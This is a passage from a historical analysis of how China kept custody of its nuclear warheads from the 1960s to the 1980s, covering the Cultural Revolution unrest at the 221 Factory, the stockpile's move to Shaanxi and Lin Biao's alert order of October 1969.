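The CMC transferred Base 22 to the Second Artillery after Mao had died and several years after the worst turmoil of the Cultural Revolution. Stokes dates the transfer to 1979, while Matthew Bruzzese, who has also studied the base, dates it to 1980. One may be using the date of the decision and the other the date the transfer was completed.

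The handover kept the warheads separate from the units that would launch them. Base 22, the central depot, became a base within the missile force, with its own commander and duties. Cunningham notes that the depot has the same military rank as a missile base. The head of a missile base therefore cannot order the depot's commander to send him a warhead.

A 2010 paper by Stokes gives reasons for keeping this division. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar and not the Lewis of Lewis and Xue, quotes its central passage in *China's Centralized Warhead Storage* (2010). According to Stokes, warheads get special treatment because they are politically significant and because an accident or unauthorised use could have such serious consequences. Stokes adds that the Second Artillery also seemed to manage warheads for the navy and the air force. An organisation that holds warheads for several forces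 has a reason to stay separate from each of them, whatever the politics.

The separation left the missile force short of expertise in warheads. Stokes reports that in 1991, analysts in the Second Artillery's own equipment department complained that the force had paid too much attention to missiles and too little to warheads. Launch battalions had not trained enough with live warheads, and few of the engineers responsible for checking the stockpile had ever inspected one by hand. More than ten years after the handover, much of the practical knowledge apparently remained with the weapons designers.

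Cunningham's date of 1984 for the force's first independent launch capability comes from Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), which argues from China's experience that a new nuclear force needs many years to reach that point. The date is plausible, because the force held its first large combined exercise only in the early 1980s, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and it could hardly have been self-sufficient while another organisation owned its warheads. But the date is a judgement about when the force had enough of what it needed to launch on its own, and outsiders can't point to a law or order from that year.

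### Insurance, laboratory habit or a slow start?

There are three possible explanations for the early split. The party may have deliberately separated the warheads from the missiles so that no general could seize a working nuclear force. The split may have been the normal result of a laboratory programme building a few weapons before anyone was ready to receive them. Or the missile force may have taken a long time to become fit to hold warheads. Which explanation is most plausible depends largely on the order of events.

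| Period | Who held the warheads | Who held missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Until 1965 | Storage unit supervised by the CMC | Artillery units (from 1959) and the test range |
| 1965–66 | Defence science commission | Artillery units and the test range |
| 1966 to 1979 or 1980 | Defence science commission | Second Artillery and the test range |
| Since 1979 or 1980 | Base 22 (now Base 67), within the missile force | The missile force's other bases |

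These dates count against political insurance as the original motive. When Jia went looking for storage sites in 1958, China had no missile units, so there was no rival force to keep the warheads from. The 1965 transfer is also evidence against it. Leaders who feared a nuclear coup would have had good reason to leave the warheads directly under the CMC, but China's leaders gave them to the organisation that designed the weapons and had a missile range. They may have felt they were giving up very little, since Nie was a trusted marshal and, by 1967, also a vice chairman of the CMC. Even so, the transfer put more nuclear power in one place, which does not fit a deliberate effort to divide it.

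The needs of a laboratory programme explain these early years much better. The depot was near the factory, and the 1971 American estimate suggested that some of its space was for inspecting and refitting weapons, which is work for the people who built them. The designs were also changing quickly, and designers want a weapon nearby while they are still revising it. The Defense Intelligence Agency counted 14 Chinese nuclear tests between October 1964 and March 1972.

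France had a similar arrangement at the same stage. When generals in Algeria rebelled in April 1961, a nuclear device was due to be tested at a site in the Sahara. Tertrais points out in the Sokolski and Tertrais volume that the rebels would have needed the cooperation of staff from France's atomic energy commission to set it off at a time of their choosing. Such an arrangement could hinder a coup even if nobody had planned it for that purpose.

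The explanation that China had too few warheads to share out is weaker. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought that China could have as many as 380 by 1972. This was an upper limit based on what its factories could produce, and the true number may have been far lower. But the agency credited China with at most 45 missile launchers and 32 medium bombers. If China had even a third of the 380 warheads, it had more than its launchers and bombers needed, and the surplus had to be stored in a depot under any system of command.

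The slow growth of the missile force best explains why the split lasted through the 1970s. Its crews began training in 1968 or 1969, and it could not launch independently until 1984, so it had limited use for warheads of its own. The delay also did little to weaken deterrence. Wu argues that foreign governments tend to assume a deployed missile works because they cannot see whether its unit can operate it. In an earlier version of the paper, Wu writes that the United States and the Soviet Union came to believe China had some ability to retaliate when it deployed the DF-3 in the mid-1970s, while China's own leaders lacked confidence until the force could launch independently. The American estimate of 1971 left unresolved whether the warheads were in a central store, at the launch bases or on the missiles. An enemy that cannot locate the warheads has to allow for the possibility that they are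 already on the missiles, so warheads kept in a mountain depot could deter almost as well as mounted ones.

Control is the obvious motive for keeping the warheads separate once the force had matured, because the leaders no longer had a technical reason to do so. If untrained crews had been the only obstacle, the CMC could have issued warheads to the brigades after 1984. The laboratory explanation also fails for this period, because the science commission had lost custody several years earlier.

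Stokes thinks this motive took hold during the Cultural Revolution. He writes that Zhou and Nie protected the nuclear programme by isolating Base 22 from the rest of the PLA, including the Second Artillery. Unrest at the 221 Factory had given them reason to do so. The date of the handover fits this motive and the slow build-up equally well, because the missile force received the base only after politics had calmed down, and it was also becoming competent in those years. Stokes says his study rests on limited historical data, and he cites no order or memoir in which a leader gives fear of a coup as the reason for keeping the warheads elsewhere.

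Bureaucratic politics may also have mattered. Logan cites Jeffrey Lewis's argument that changes in China's missile forces have usually followed changes in political conditions and bureaucratic structure much more than strategy. The science commission was more powerful than the young Second Artillery and could probably have kept Base 22 for years without a strategic justification. The commission's influence declined in the 1980s as Nie and his successor, Zhang Aiping, departed. The handover of Base 22 came slightly before that decline, so bureaucratic politics is a partial explanation at best.

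The evidence best supports the view that the split began as a laboratory's working practice and later acquired a political purpose. The leaders gave up little by keeping it. Wu records that Deng Xiaoping, who led China after Mao, remarked in 1983 that the country's nuclear weapons were only symbolic in the long run. A leader who thought that would have had no reason to rush warheads to the brigades.

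## Did Beijing come close to losing control of its warheads in 1966 and 1967?

Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution in May 1966. He called on young people to root out "revisionists", who he said were betraying socialism from inside the party. Stokes thinks Mao mainly wanted to rebuild his power after the economic failure of the Great Leap Forward, and to silence his critics. Students formed bands of Red Guards, who denounced and often beat teachers and officials, and rebel groups in factories turned on their managers. In January 1967 rebels began to "seize power" from ministries and provincial governments, and Mao's senior aides took the campaign into the army. The CIA's *Mao's "Cultural Revolution" in 1967* (1968) starts from the view that Mao had either initiated or approved the policies behind the upheaval. Mao, who had the most authority over China's nuclear weapons, was therefore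 also encouraging the disorder around them.

For some months Beijing lost control of much of the workforce at its nuclear weapons plant, and officials feared for a train that was due to carry warheads. But no published account describes a faction getting hold of a finished warhead. Several of the most alarming episodes are reported in only one source, Stokes's chapter in the Sokolski and Tertrais volume.

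### A divided factory

In September 1966 the engineers at the 221 Factory split into rival factions, one of which backed the radicals. Science and Technology Daily (2024), a Chinese state newspaper, describes how staff there cut high explosive with copper saws, using cold water for cooling, and melted it in steam-heated, double-walled aluminium pots. A fight in one of those workshops could have caused a disaster. The factory also assembled the devices for China's first 16 nuclear explosions, so a strike or an occupation could have halted the programme.

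The engineers knew how to assemble and detonate a bomb, so a faction of them that took a warhead would have needed no outside help to set it off. China probably had no locks in those years that would have stopped them.

Most finished warheads were probably some distance away, in the tunnel where Base 22's storage unit kept them. Stokes reports no split among that unit's soldiers. He also reports that Base 22's political commissar, Yao Shumei, stayed in the post until 1979. Commissars did much to enforce the Cultural Revolution inside the army, so a new one could have brought the campaign into the depot. Separate custody still gave some protection, since the depot apparently stayed united when the factory split in 1966.

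But every warhead began at the factory, so anyone who seized it at the right moment would have found a nuclear weapon there. Zhang (2024) writes in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* that staff finished building an experimental hydrogen device on 18 December 1966, about three months after the split. By June 1967 they had made two full-size hydrogen bombs. One exploded with the force of 3.3 million tons of TNT, and the other was stored at the factory as a spare.

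### The train and the missile test

Finished warheads were most at risk on the railway. According to a CIA study, Red Guards had begun travelling round the country in earnest in September, and they were commandeering trains. One train was due to take warheads from Qinghai to a missile test in October. Kulacki (2015), citing Chinese histories, reports in *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* that the leaders of the storage facility called Zhou Enlai and begged him to keep the Red Guards off that train.

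Gregory Kulacki, an American specialist on China's nuclear programme, presents this as a fear of delay, because the test could not take place without the train. It was also a custody problem, because students who seized the train to get to Beijing might have unknowingly taken a nuclear warhead with them. Kulacki mentions no attempt to seize the train, and the test went ahead on 27 October.

Stokes and Kulacki disagree about who was in command of that test. Stokes writes that the Second Artillery, inspired by radical calls to speed up the weapons programme, fired the missile over populated areas in what "appeared to some as an unauthorized test". If the test was unauthorized, soldiers acted on their own with a live warhead in the autumn of 1966, and Beijing had already lost control.

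Stokes doesn't say who the "some" were. His only source is an extract from Nie Rongzhen's memoirs, which a Chinese magazine printed in 1985. In the passage he quotes, Nie worries that the warhead might have exploded early, fallen after launch or flown beyond the target area. Nie also calls the launch "a somewhat risky assignment", and an assignment normally comes from a superior. Kulacki points out that the same extract describes a careful process by which Mao and Zhou authorised the test. The extract therefore contradicts Stokes on who ordered the test, though it supports him on the danger.

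In Kulacki's account, preparations began after a CMC meeting early in 1966, at which the technical institutes reported on whether such a test could succeed. On 11 March Zhou chaired a meeting at the Great Hall of the People that decided to go ahead. This was five months before the Cultural Revolution by Kulacki's dating, or two months by the usual starting date of 16 May, so there were no Red Guards yet to demand a test. Zhou admitted at the end of the meeting that if the worst happened it would be a crime against the Chinese people, and the participants left without applauding. They accepted the risk because China had no way to fire the missile over open ocean, and because its bombers were too easy to shoot down to deter anyone.

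The case that the missile test was authorised is strong, and Stokes offers no evidence against it. Kulacki cites official histories that attribute the launch to Zhou and Nie. He concedes that independent scholars can't check the archives behind them, but these histories appeared after the party had condemned the Cultural Revolution, when their writers had every reason to blame radicals for a launch that could have killed a great many people. The Shanghai newspaper's account, which places Nie at the launch site and Zhou on the telephone, also supports this attribution. Kulacki does overstate what he is rebutting, however. Stokes never wrote that Red Guards fired the missile; a journalist made that claim in 2014, and Kulacki conflates it with Stokes's.

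The test is better evidence of control than of a loss of control. During nationwide turmoil, the leaders had a warhead moved to a launch site, fitted to a missile and fired when they chose. Much of the army also seems to have been working normally, since a CIA report (1967) mentions a normal rotation in the armed forces in late October.

Even so, control depended heavily on individuals. Zhou headed the Central Special Committee, a group of senior officials that had overseen the bomb since 1962, and Nie ran the programme for him. The CMC did not issue its regulations for commanding the missile force until the following year. Radicals in the laboratories were already challenging Nie's leadership. If they had forced him out, it is unclear who would have had the authority to take over and be obeyed.

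### The threats of early 1967

By January 1967 radicals from outside the programme were also trying to take it over. Stokes reports that Mao Yuanxin, Mao Zedong's nephew, led a group from an important military institute in Harbin, in the far north-east, that tried to seize nuclear facilities. Nie ordered the group's interception. Stokes doesn't say which facilities it was heading for, how large it was or where Nie's men stopped it.

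On this evidence, the Harbin group threatened laboratories or plant but never reached them. The politics of the episode are more worrying, because whoever stopped Mao's nephew had to guess whether he or Nie was acting as Mao wanted. They followed Nie, but might not have if Mao had publicly backed his nephew.

Rebels were also fighting over the Seventh Ministry of Machine Building, which developed China's missiles. Fei Ming Ti's *Behind-the-Scenes Story of the Yielding of Power in the Seventh Ministry* (1967), a 17 February article in a rebel group's newspaper, celebrates a "power struggle" that had spread across the country. The fight over the ministry could delay missiles and ruin careers, but the ministry did not have custody of the warheads.

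Wang Enmao, by contrast, already had troops. He was Xinjiang's military commander and party chief, and the Lop Nor nuclear test base was in his region. According to Stokes, he threatened in February 1967 to take the base by force unless Mao restrained the Red Guards. Tertrais, in the introduction to the same volume, dates the threat to around December 1966 and calls it indirect.

How dangerous the threat was depends on its date. Zhang writes that workers moved the experimental hydrogen device to a 102-metre tower at Lop Nor on 26 December and that the test took place two days later. If Wang had seized the base just before the test, he would have captured a complete nuclear device. He could hardly have used it in battle, because it weighed roughly 1.5 tonnes and was designed to explode on a tower, but he could have held it hostage. In February there was probably no device at the base, because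 the parts for the next test did not leave Qinghai until 8 June, so a threat then would have put only the test site and the schedule at risk.

The evidence for the threat is weak. Stokes's paragraph on these events has only one note, at the end, after his account of the events in Qinghai. The note cites two pages of a general history of the Cultural Revolution. Stokes doesn't say how Mao replied. Nie was at Lop Nor on 30 and 31 December planning the next test, so any threat that month had not stopped work there.

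Wang had local reasons to want the Red Guards under control. An article in 记忆 ("Remembrance"), a Chinese journal of research on the Cultural Revolution, describes Xinjiang as a border region with three separate but connected power structures: the regional government, the military region, and the Production and Construction Corps. Conflicts inside the Corps deeply affected the whole region. If Wang did make the threat, he was probably trying to restore order in Xinjiang by threatening something that Beijing valued and that he could reach.

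It would still be the closest the nuclear programme came to the problem of the warlord years, with a general using his troops to bargain with the party. The party usually guarded against this by placing a commissar beside each commander, but that was little help in Xinjiang, where the commander was also the senior party official.

### The killings in Xining

The worst violence took place in Xining, the capital of Qinghai, about 85 kilometres from the 221 Factory. A radical faction at the factory had accused the factory's leaders of revisionism, and it helped occupy the building of the provincial newspaper, the *Qinghai Daily*.

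The army had recently gained more freedom to act against such groups. In an eight-point order on 28 January, the CMC told the military to take harsh measures against proven counter-revolutionaries. The 8964 Museum, an online human rights museum, describes this order as the background to the killings and says the army arrested millions of rebels between February and May.

According to Stokes, on 23 February Beijing authorised military control of newspapers and radio stations and ordered Liu Xianquan, the commander of the Qinghai Military District, to occupy the newspaper building. His deputy, Zhao Yongfu, took it by armed force, killing 169 civilians and injuring 178. The crackdown spread through the city the next day and caused a dozen more casualties at a college. Stokes does not say whether Beijing had approved the use of gunfire.

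Nobody reports that a warhead or a weapons workshop was in danger that day. But people from the bomb factory had helped occupy the newspaper, and the army had shown it would shoot. If the same confrontation had happened at the factory, soldiers would have been firing at engineers in buildings full of high explosive.

Ten days later, on 5 March, Zhou authorised martial law in Qinghai at Nie's urging and assigned the PLA to take control of the 221 Factory. Jia Qianrui, the general who had chosen the first warhead storage site, led a five-member committee that oversaw the military command there. A regiment from Base 22 had already been guarding the factory, but the army was now also in charge of the people inside.

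The takeover seems to have worked quickly. The factory finished making the first full-size hydrogen bomb on 5 June, and an aircraft dropped it over Lop Nor on 17 June. Zhang writes that planners had first set the test for 1 October, so it took place more than three months early despite the turmoil. The Cultural Revolution had done more harm to the schedule in 1966, when the design of the experimental device fell behind. Politics may also have made people rush. Tertrais reports that a test in December 1967 was seen as a "fizzle" due to a hasty detonation.

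### How Zhou and Nie protected the programme

Zhou and Nie tried milder measures before they resorted to martial law. Kulacki writes that Nie asked Zhou for an order banning Red Guard activities inside the nuclear complex, including wall posters, mass protests and "struggle sessions", in which crowds humiliated people they accused of opposing the revolution. Nie also went to the test sites and supervised the missile launch in October and the hydrogen test in December.

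They also placed great importance on the loyalty of Base 22's staff, and they had good reason to keep the base isolated from the missile force. Tertrais describes the Second Artillery as "rife with rivalries and power struggles" throughout 1966 and 1967. If a missile unit had held its own warheads, one of the force's factions could have tried to take control of it.

Rivalry with France helped too. In January 1967 Peng Huanwu, a deputy director of the academy that designed the bombs, speculated that France would test a hydrogen bomb that year. The scientists moved their own test forward to beat it. Zhang writes that this goal eased the quarrels that had begun in the academy's theoretical division. (France did not test its first hydrogen bomb until August 1968.)

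Many radicals wanted China to have the bomb as much as Zhou and Nie did. According to Stokes, Red Guards championed nuclear weapons and compared the atom bomb's force with the creative force of radicalism. They fought over who should run the programme, but no published account describes an attempt to destroy it. A movement opposed to nuclear weapons would have been much harder to keep out of the workshops.

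Zhou and Nie protected the weapons better than they protected the people who made them. The Independent's *Plant 221* reports that thousands of scientists and technicians were persecuted. Nearly every protective measure depended on Mao's tolerance, because Zhou's orders would have had little effect if Mao had openly opposed them. Stokes concludes that physical security can't protect an arsenal from political chaos at the top of the government.

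### Why the warheads moved to Shaanxi

Stokes writes that shortly after the Xining killings, leaders in Beijing ordered preparations to move weapons production and storage to safer areas in the interior. The stockpile's move to Taibai County in Shaanxi was under way by 1969. Stokes says there is too little information to determine the reason, but suggests that the leaders may have wanted to get the warheads away from the unrest, protect them from a Soviet attack, carry out an older plan, or make room for a larger force.

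| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1958 | Jia's survey identifies Taibai as a possible reserve site |
| 1961 | Workers complete the Baoji–Chengdu railway through the nearby mountains |
| 1965 | The government sets up a missile engine complex in the county next to Taibai |
| February 1967 | The army kills 169 civilians in Xining; preparations for the move begin soon after |
| 1968–69 | Missile troops start training on the DF-2 |
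| March 1969 | Chinese and Soviet troops fight on the border |
| By 1969 | The stockpile starts to move |
| After March 1972 | The 221 Factory is still assembling nuclear devices |

The 1958 survey helps explain why the leaders chose Taibai. They already had a candidate site, beneath a granite mountain 3,767 metres high, and by 1961 there was a railway nearby. The survey doesn't explain why the warheads left Qinghai about ten years later. Stokes mentions a claim that planners intended to build the Taibai complex as early as 1960 and that the government created the county for it. If so, the move may simply have completed an old plan, but the claim comes from a blog.

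China already feared a foreign attack before the border fighting of 1969. In the mid-1960s it began building up industry deep inland in case of war, a programme known as the Third Line. FAS's *Northwest Nuclear Weapons Research and Design Academy*, a profile of the Qinghai complex, links the complex's relocation to this programme. The engine complex near Taibai dates from 1965, before the Red Guards existed. The stockpile might therefore have moved inland even without the Cultural Revolution.

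The Soviet threat became more urgent in 1969. On 15 March Mao said that the whole country should prepare for a Soviet invasion, according to the Wilson Center's *Mao Zedong's Talk at a Meeting of the Central Cultural Revolution Group* (1969). If preparations for the move had begun in 1967, the crisis could have sped it up but not started it. Taibai is roughly 300 kilometres further south than the 221 Factory, which would have helped against a raid across the border. The granite was probably more useful against missiles than the extra distance.

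The need for space fits the timing fairly well. The missile force was starting to train with the DF-2, and Stokes suggests that more missiles may have required a larger depot. A site near a main railway was also better placed to supply missile units around the country. But both reasons would have applied even if the factory and the streets of Xining had been calm, so they are little evidence of what the leaders feared.

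The strongest evidence that unrest mattered is that China began moving warheads out of Qinghai before it closed the 221 Factory there. The factory assembled the devices for China's first 16 nuclear tests, and by the American count only 14 had taken place by March 1972. China therefore kept making bombs in Qinghai for at least two years after it began moving its stockpile to Shaanxi, and newly made warheads had to travel farther to the depot. A planner worried about the workforce would have moved the warheads first, while one worried only about Soviet bombers had good reason to start with the factory, which was easier to hit than a tunnel. The order may also have had a practical cause, since a new weapons factory probably takes longer to build than a new storage tunnel.

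Moving the warheads to Shaanxi separated them from a divided workforce but did not put them beyond the reach of the Cultural Revolution. Red Guards and army units were still fighting across the country through the summer of 1967. Leaders are unlikely to have waited until 1969 to move the warheads if they expected someone to seize them soon. Martial law dealt with the immediate danger, and the move was a longer-term precaution.

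Most likely, the leaders were already inclined to move the stockpile because of the danger of war, and the unrest in Qinghai made them more willing to do so. This judgement is tentative because Stokes gives no specific source for his statement that preparations began after the killings, and without that date the case that unrest contributed is much weaker.

### Did the turmoil create today's system?

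Stokes argues that the Cultural Revolution left China with a lasting preference for secure warheads over ready ones. He first writes that the experience "may have contributed" to this preference. Later in the chapter he writes that the events "shaped" the modern system, but he cites no document to support the stronger wording.

The Cultural Revolution can't explain how the system began, because the separate storage unit predates it. Mao's ideas about nuclear weapons also gave him little reason to want them ready at short notice. Zhang quotes Mao's instructions, passed on by a minister in January 1965, that China would make atomic bombs, but not too many, to scare enemies and embolden itself.

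Other countries' experience also counts against a simple link between turmoil and central storage. The Soviet Union had no Cultural Revolution, yet a special directorate of its defence ministry held nuclear weapons in custody at purpose-built storage sites, as Nikolai Sokov describes in the Sokolski and Tertrais volume. China relied on Soviet advice in the programme's early years and may have copied this arrangement. France faced a military revolt around the time of a nuclear test in 1961 but later kept nuclear-armed bombers and submarines on alert.

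The thesis is more convincing as an explanation of why the system lasted. Deng Xiaoping, one of Mao's main targets in the Cultural Revolution, was leading China around 1980, when the missile force took over Base 22 but kept it separate from the launch units. He and other survivors had seen students, workers and soldiers turn on party officials, and memories of 1967 could easily have influenced that compromise. But any party leadership that wanted firm control might have made the same choice.

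The warheads were most exposed in 1966 while they were on a train, so the leaders could instead have concluded that they should store warheads at the missile bases. Warheads kept in a central depot have to travel to the bases in a crisis, and Stokes acknowledges that they are most vulnerable to theft or accident while moving. Storing them at the bases would have reduced this danger, but the leaders would have had to trust the base commanders with them. Their decision to keep the central depot suggests that they worried more about an officer like Wang Enmao than about Red Guards on the railway.

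Stokes also wrote in 2013 that the legacy of the Cultural Revolution could lead China to limit the size of its arsenal, because such a centralised system favours a small one. At the time he saw no clear sign of a significant increase. The US government estimates that the arsenal tripled between 2019 and 2025, so the memory of 1967 no longer keeps it small, if it ever did.

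## What did the alert of October 1969 reveal about control at the top?

On 17 or 18 October 1969, Lin Biao put the whole PLA on emergency alert, probably including its new missile units. Historians still disagree about whether Mao had approved the order. Lin was defence minister and a vice chairman of the CMC, and the party had named him Mao's successor in its charter that April. The threats to China's nuclear weapons in 1966 and 1967 had come from people with less authority, including students, divided engineers and a regional commander.

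### From a river island to a nuclear scare

China and the Soviet Union fell out during the early 1960s, and both later moved more troops to their border. On 2 March 1969, Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River. Soviet forces struck back on 15 March but failed to take the island. *Restoring Chaos to History* (Lüthi 2012) estimates that the two clashes killed 30 Chinese and at least 91 Soviets. Within hours of the second clash, Soviet radio broadcasts in Chinese hinted at nuclear war.

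On 21 March the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao. The Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element", refused to connect him and hung up, which shocked Zhou Enlai. By following the party's line on Soviet leaders, the operator had prevented the leaders of two nuclear-armed states from talking during a border war.

Beijing dismissed the first Soviet nuclear threats. According to Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, it began to take them seriously after two events in August 1969. On 13 August, a large Soviet ambush on the western border surprised Mao. Five days later, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch what the United States would do if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear installations. On 27 August, the CIA's director told the press that Moscow had been sounding out other governments about such a strike. Declassified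 papers collected by the National Security Archive (2001) show that some American officials also thought an attack was possible.

Gerson found no evidence that Soviet leaders seriously considered a nuclear strike, and thinks they made the threats to force China to negotiate. If so, the threats worked, because Zhou met Kosygin at Beijing airport on 11 September. But Kosygin never explicitly ruled out a nuclear attack, and Mao and Lin came to see his visit as cover for one. Lin ordered the PLA onto full alert by 30 September, expecting an attack on the National Day holiday. When none came, Chinese leaders began to fear an attack on 20 October, the day border talks were due to open in Beijing.

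In ChinaTalk's interview *Lin Biao*, the historian Yu Ruxin argues that Mao knew an all-out war would never happen and exaggerated the danger to strengthen his own power. Yu's evidence includes the small number of troops in Mongolia and the slow Mongolian response when Lin's plane crashed there in 1971. The slow response is weak evidence of what Mao believed two years earlier. Yu's argument fits the spring of 1969 better than the autumn, when Mao himself left the capital.

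### Three leaders in three cities

By mid-October Mao was in Wuhan and Lin was in Suzhou, about 600 kilometres away, while Zhou stayed in Beijing. Lüthi writes that the leaders scattered to avoid capture and be able to organise guerrilla war. O'Neill's *Nixon intervention saved China from Soviet nuclear attack* reports that the general staff moved into a bunker in the hills outside Beijing, and that Lin ordered 940,000 soldiers, 4,000 aircraft and 600 vessels to leave their bases. These figures call for caution because the article also credits an American nuclear threat with preventing a Soviet attack, a claim for which Gerson found no archival support.

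The dispersal made it more likely that some leaders would survive, but it separated the CMC's chairman from the vice chairman who was running the army. From Suzhou, Lin dictated an urgent instruction on guarding against a surprise attack. In it, he told commanders to form small command teams at once and take up their wartime posts. The general staff sent it out as "Vice Chairman Lin's No. 1 Order".

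Cunningham and Lüthi date the order to 17 October, and Gerson dates the nuclear alert to 18 October. Lin may have dictated the instruction on the 17th and the staff may have issued it on the 18th, although one Chinese biography dates the dictation to the 18th.

### Had Mao approved the order?

That biography, *张春桥：1949及其后* ("Zhang Chunqiao: 1949 and After"), is about a radical leader whom Lin detested. In its account, Lin acted without Mao's approval. Zhou forwarded the paper to Mao, and Wang Dongxing, an aide travelling with Mao, delivered it. Mao read it, looked displeased and told Wang to burn it. The biographer thinks Lin was testing whether his position as successor was real, and calls Lin's order a challenge to Mao.

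The events also fit a more innocent explanation. Lin may have thought an attack was two or three days away, issued the order and reported it to Mao afterwards. According to some accounts, the report reached Mao on 19 October. A plotter would have had little reason to let Zhou and Mao see the report so soon.

A third possibility is that Mao had approved the alert in substance, even if he had not seen this order. The evidence is circumstantial. Mao and Zhou had ordered a general mobilisation in August, and Lin had already put the army on full alert in September without any recorded objection from Mao. Mao had also left Beijing because of the same expected attack. An army commander could reasonably have concluded that Mao wanted the troops ready.

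Almost everyone who later described these events had something to gain. After Lin died fleeing China in 1971, the party had to explain how Mao's chosen successor had become a traitor, and an unauthorised alert was useful evidence. Lin's radical rivals helped prepare the official case against him, and the party kept its main conclusions even after those rivals fell from power. Lin's relatives and former subordinates, who had reputations to restore, have since published more sympathetic accounts.

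Wang is a particularly problematic source. Only he and Mao appear in the "burn it" story, so it probably comes from him. The biography describes Wang as Lin's most important ally in 1969 and accuses him of misleading Lin's generals about what Mao wanted. After Lin's fall, it would have suited Wang to be remembered as standing beside Mao when Mao rejected the order. Yu warns that historians of this period rely too much on memoirs because the archives are closed.

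Lin most likely acted within a policy Mao had set, gave this order without asking Mao first, and told him soon afterwards. The biography does not say that Mao cancelled the alert, and Lin remained his successor for almost two more years. Lin's staying in place is only modest evidence of his innocence, since Mao could be patient with people he meant to remove. Mao later said he had decided in January 1965 to remove Liu Shaoqi, his previous heir, and he waited more than a year to act.

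### What was there to alert?

Cunningham calls the October 1969 alert the only known alert of China's nuclear missile units, but warns that there is very little reliable information about their part in it. She cites Lewis and Xue, who say Lin's order explicitly included the missile force, but she also notes Wu's point that the force was too weak, and the DF-2's range too short, to hit a Soviet city.

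The two claims are compatible. Lewis and Xue describe an order and Wu describes what the missiles could do, and a frightened commander can alert a unit even if it is of little use. Wu's point about range also depends on where the missiles were. The DF-2 flew 894 kilometres in the 1966 test, and Khabarovsk, Blagoveshchensk and Vladivostok are all close to the Chinese border. Missiles based in the north-east could have reached those cities, but they could not have reached Moscow or Leningrad from anywhere in China.

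The force was weak. The CIA estimated that China had fewer than ten DF-2s, and the United States estimated that the missile crews had been training for 14 months at most. Mao had told an Australian communist in November 1968 that China was in a sense "still a non-nuclear power". Gerson argues that Beijing relied on its huge army to deter Moscow, by threatening an endless ground war if the Soviets attacked.

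The missile units also had no warheads of their own. The defence science commission held them and was moving the stockpile to Shaanxi at the time. A missile unit could have recalled its crews, checked its fuel and moved its missiles out of sight on Lin's order alone. Preparing a nuclear strike also required someone to release warheads from the store and send them across the country. No published account describes such a transfer, and Lin gave the order only two or three days before the feared attack.

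Gerson writes that China put its nuclear forces on "full alert", and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023) uses the same phrase. The phrase may well describe the crews, but there is no evidence that it describes the warheads. If the September alert order covered the whole PLA, it should have included the missile force, and October would have been the second nuclear alert. Either Lin left the missile units out in September or historians have counted one long alert as a single event.

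An alert without warheads could still have been dangerous because Soviet observers who saw missile crews getting ready could not have known whether the missiles were armed. Moscow had also been hinting for two months that it might strike first. The talks opened on 20 October, and no attack followed.

### Which leader should an officer obey?

A missile commander who received the order on 18 October got it through the general staff, in the name of Lin, the CMC's vice chairman. Lüthi notes that a working group under Huang Yongsheng, one of Lin's protégés, did most of the commission's planning, so an order from Lin's circle was not unusual. The party's charter also named Lin as Mao's successor, so a political commissar who checked the order against the party's line would have found good reason to obey it.

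The PLA's party branches and commissars could not help with this problem. They work against a general who openly defies the party centre, as Zhang Guotao did, but in 1969 Lin was part of the centre. Obeying the alert order could have been disloyal to Mao if he opposed it, and refusing would have been mutiny if he had approved it. With Mao in Wuhan and an attack supposedly two days away, an officer had no obvious way to find out whether Mao had approved the order.

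Separate custody of the warheads offered some unplanned protection. To use the bomb without Mao's consent, Lin would have needed cooperation from the defence science commission, whose head, Nie Rongzhen, was on bad terms with him. Lüthi writes that Lin and Mao's wife, Jiang Qing, had attacked Nie and three other marshals in October 1968 and forced them out of their party positions. But Nie had also left Beijing during the dispersal, and the guards at the warhead store were PLA soldiers, who might have obeyed an order from the general staff without asking him.

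### From Lushan to the crash in Mongolia

Mao began to undermine Lin's position in 1970. According to the biography, at a meeting on his train in April, Mao said that he was old and Lin was unwell, and asked whom Lin planned to hand over to. Mao then suggested Zhang Chunqiao, who was sitting with them. Lin did not know how to answer.

In August the leaders met at Lushan. Lin wanted to attack Zhang for opposing a description of Mao as a genius. According to the biography, Lin told Mao in advance what he would say, and Mao agreed as long as Lin named nobody. Lin's generals then tried to turn the delegates against Zhang. Mao sided with Zhang's camp, and party histories later presented the meeting as part of Lin's bid for power. If the biography is right, Lin had Mao's prior approval and was still accused later of acting against him, and the same could have happened with the No. 1 Order.

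Lin, his wife Ye Qun and their son Lin Liguo died on 13 September 1971, when their plane crashed in Mongolia. Yu relies heavily on a statement that Lin's daughter, Lin Liheng, wrote six weeks later. She wrote that her brother said he meant to kill Mao and would flee if he failed, and that Lin Biao had at first refused to leave but gave in to his wife. Yu argues that she could not have invented more than 20,000 characters so quickly. That gives little reason to trust the statement, since she was writing about a disgraced father for the people investigating him. But a coup plan attributed to her brother and the memories of two of Lin's guards support parts of her account.

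The problem of 1969 recurred on a smaller scale on Lin Biao's last night. Lin Liheng warned the guards that her family was about to flee, but they did not dare to believe her. Yu told ChinaTalk that the pilot took off because Lin Biao was the country's second-ranking leader, and that he may have thought he was flying a special mission. Yu suspects that the pilot later had doubts and deliberately wrecked the landing, but says this is a guess.

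Nothing in these accounts suggests that Lin or his son tried to get a nuclear weapon. Lin's ally Wu Faxian commanded the air force and its nuclear-capable bombers, but without custody of the bombs, Lin's faction would not automatically have had a nuclear weapon in a coup.

### What changed afterwards

The purge that followed is well documented. Lin's leading generals lost their posts, and the air force had no commander until 1973. There is much less evidence that the rules of nuclear command changed. Cunningham mentions no revision of the 1967 regulations after Lin's death, and she does not connect his fall with the automated command network, which the PLA began planning after 1973.

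She mentions that Soviet jamming reportedly cut communications between front-line units and their superiors during the 1969 border crisis, which is said to have shown the PLA how fragile its command system would be in a war. She thinks the jamming probably did not affect the nuclear units.

The warheads stayed with the defence science commission for about another eight years. The chairman responsibility system of 1982 would have settled whether Mao or Lin had the higher authority in a dispute over the alert. No published document connects that rule to Lin, though it may have been a response to him. The rule would not have been enough in October 1969, because a missile officer also needed a way to check whether Mao had consented.

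## Where are the warheads kept, and how does one reach a missile?

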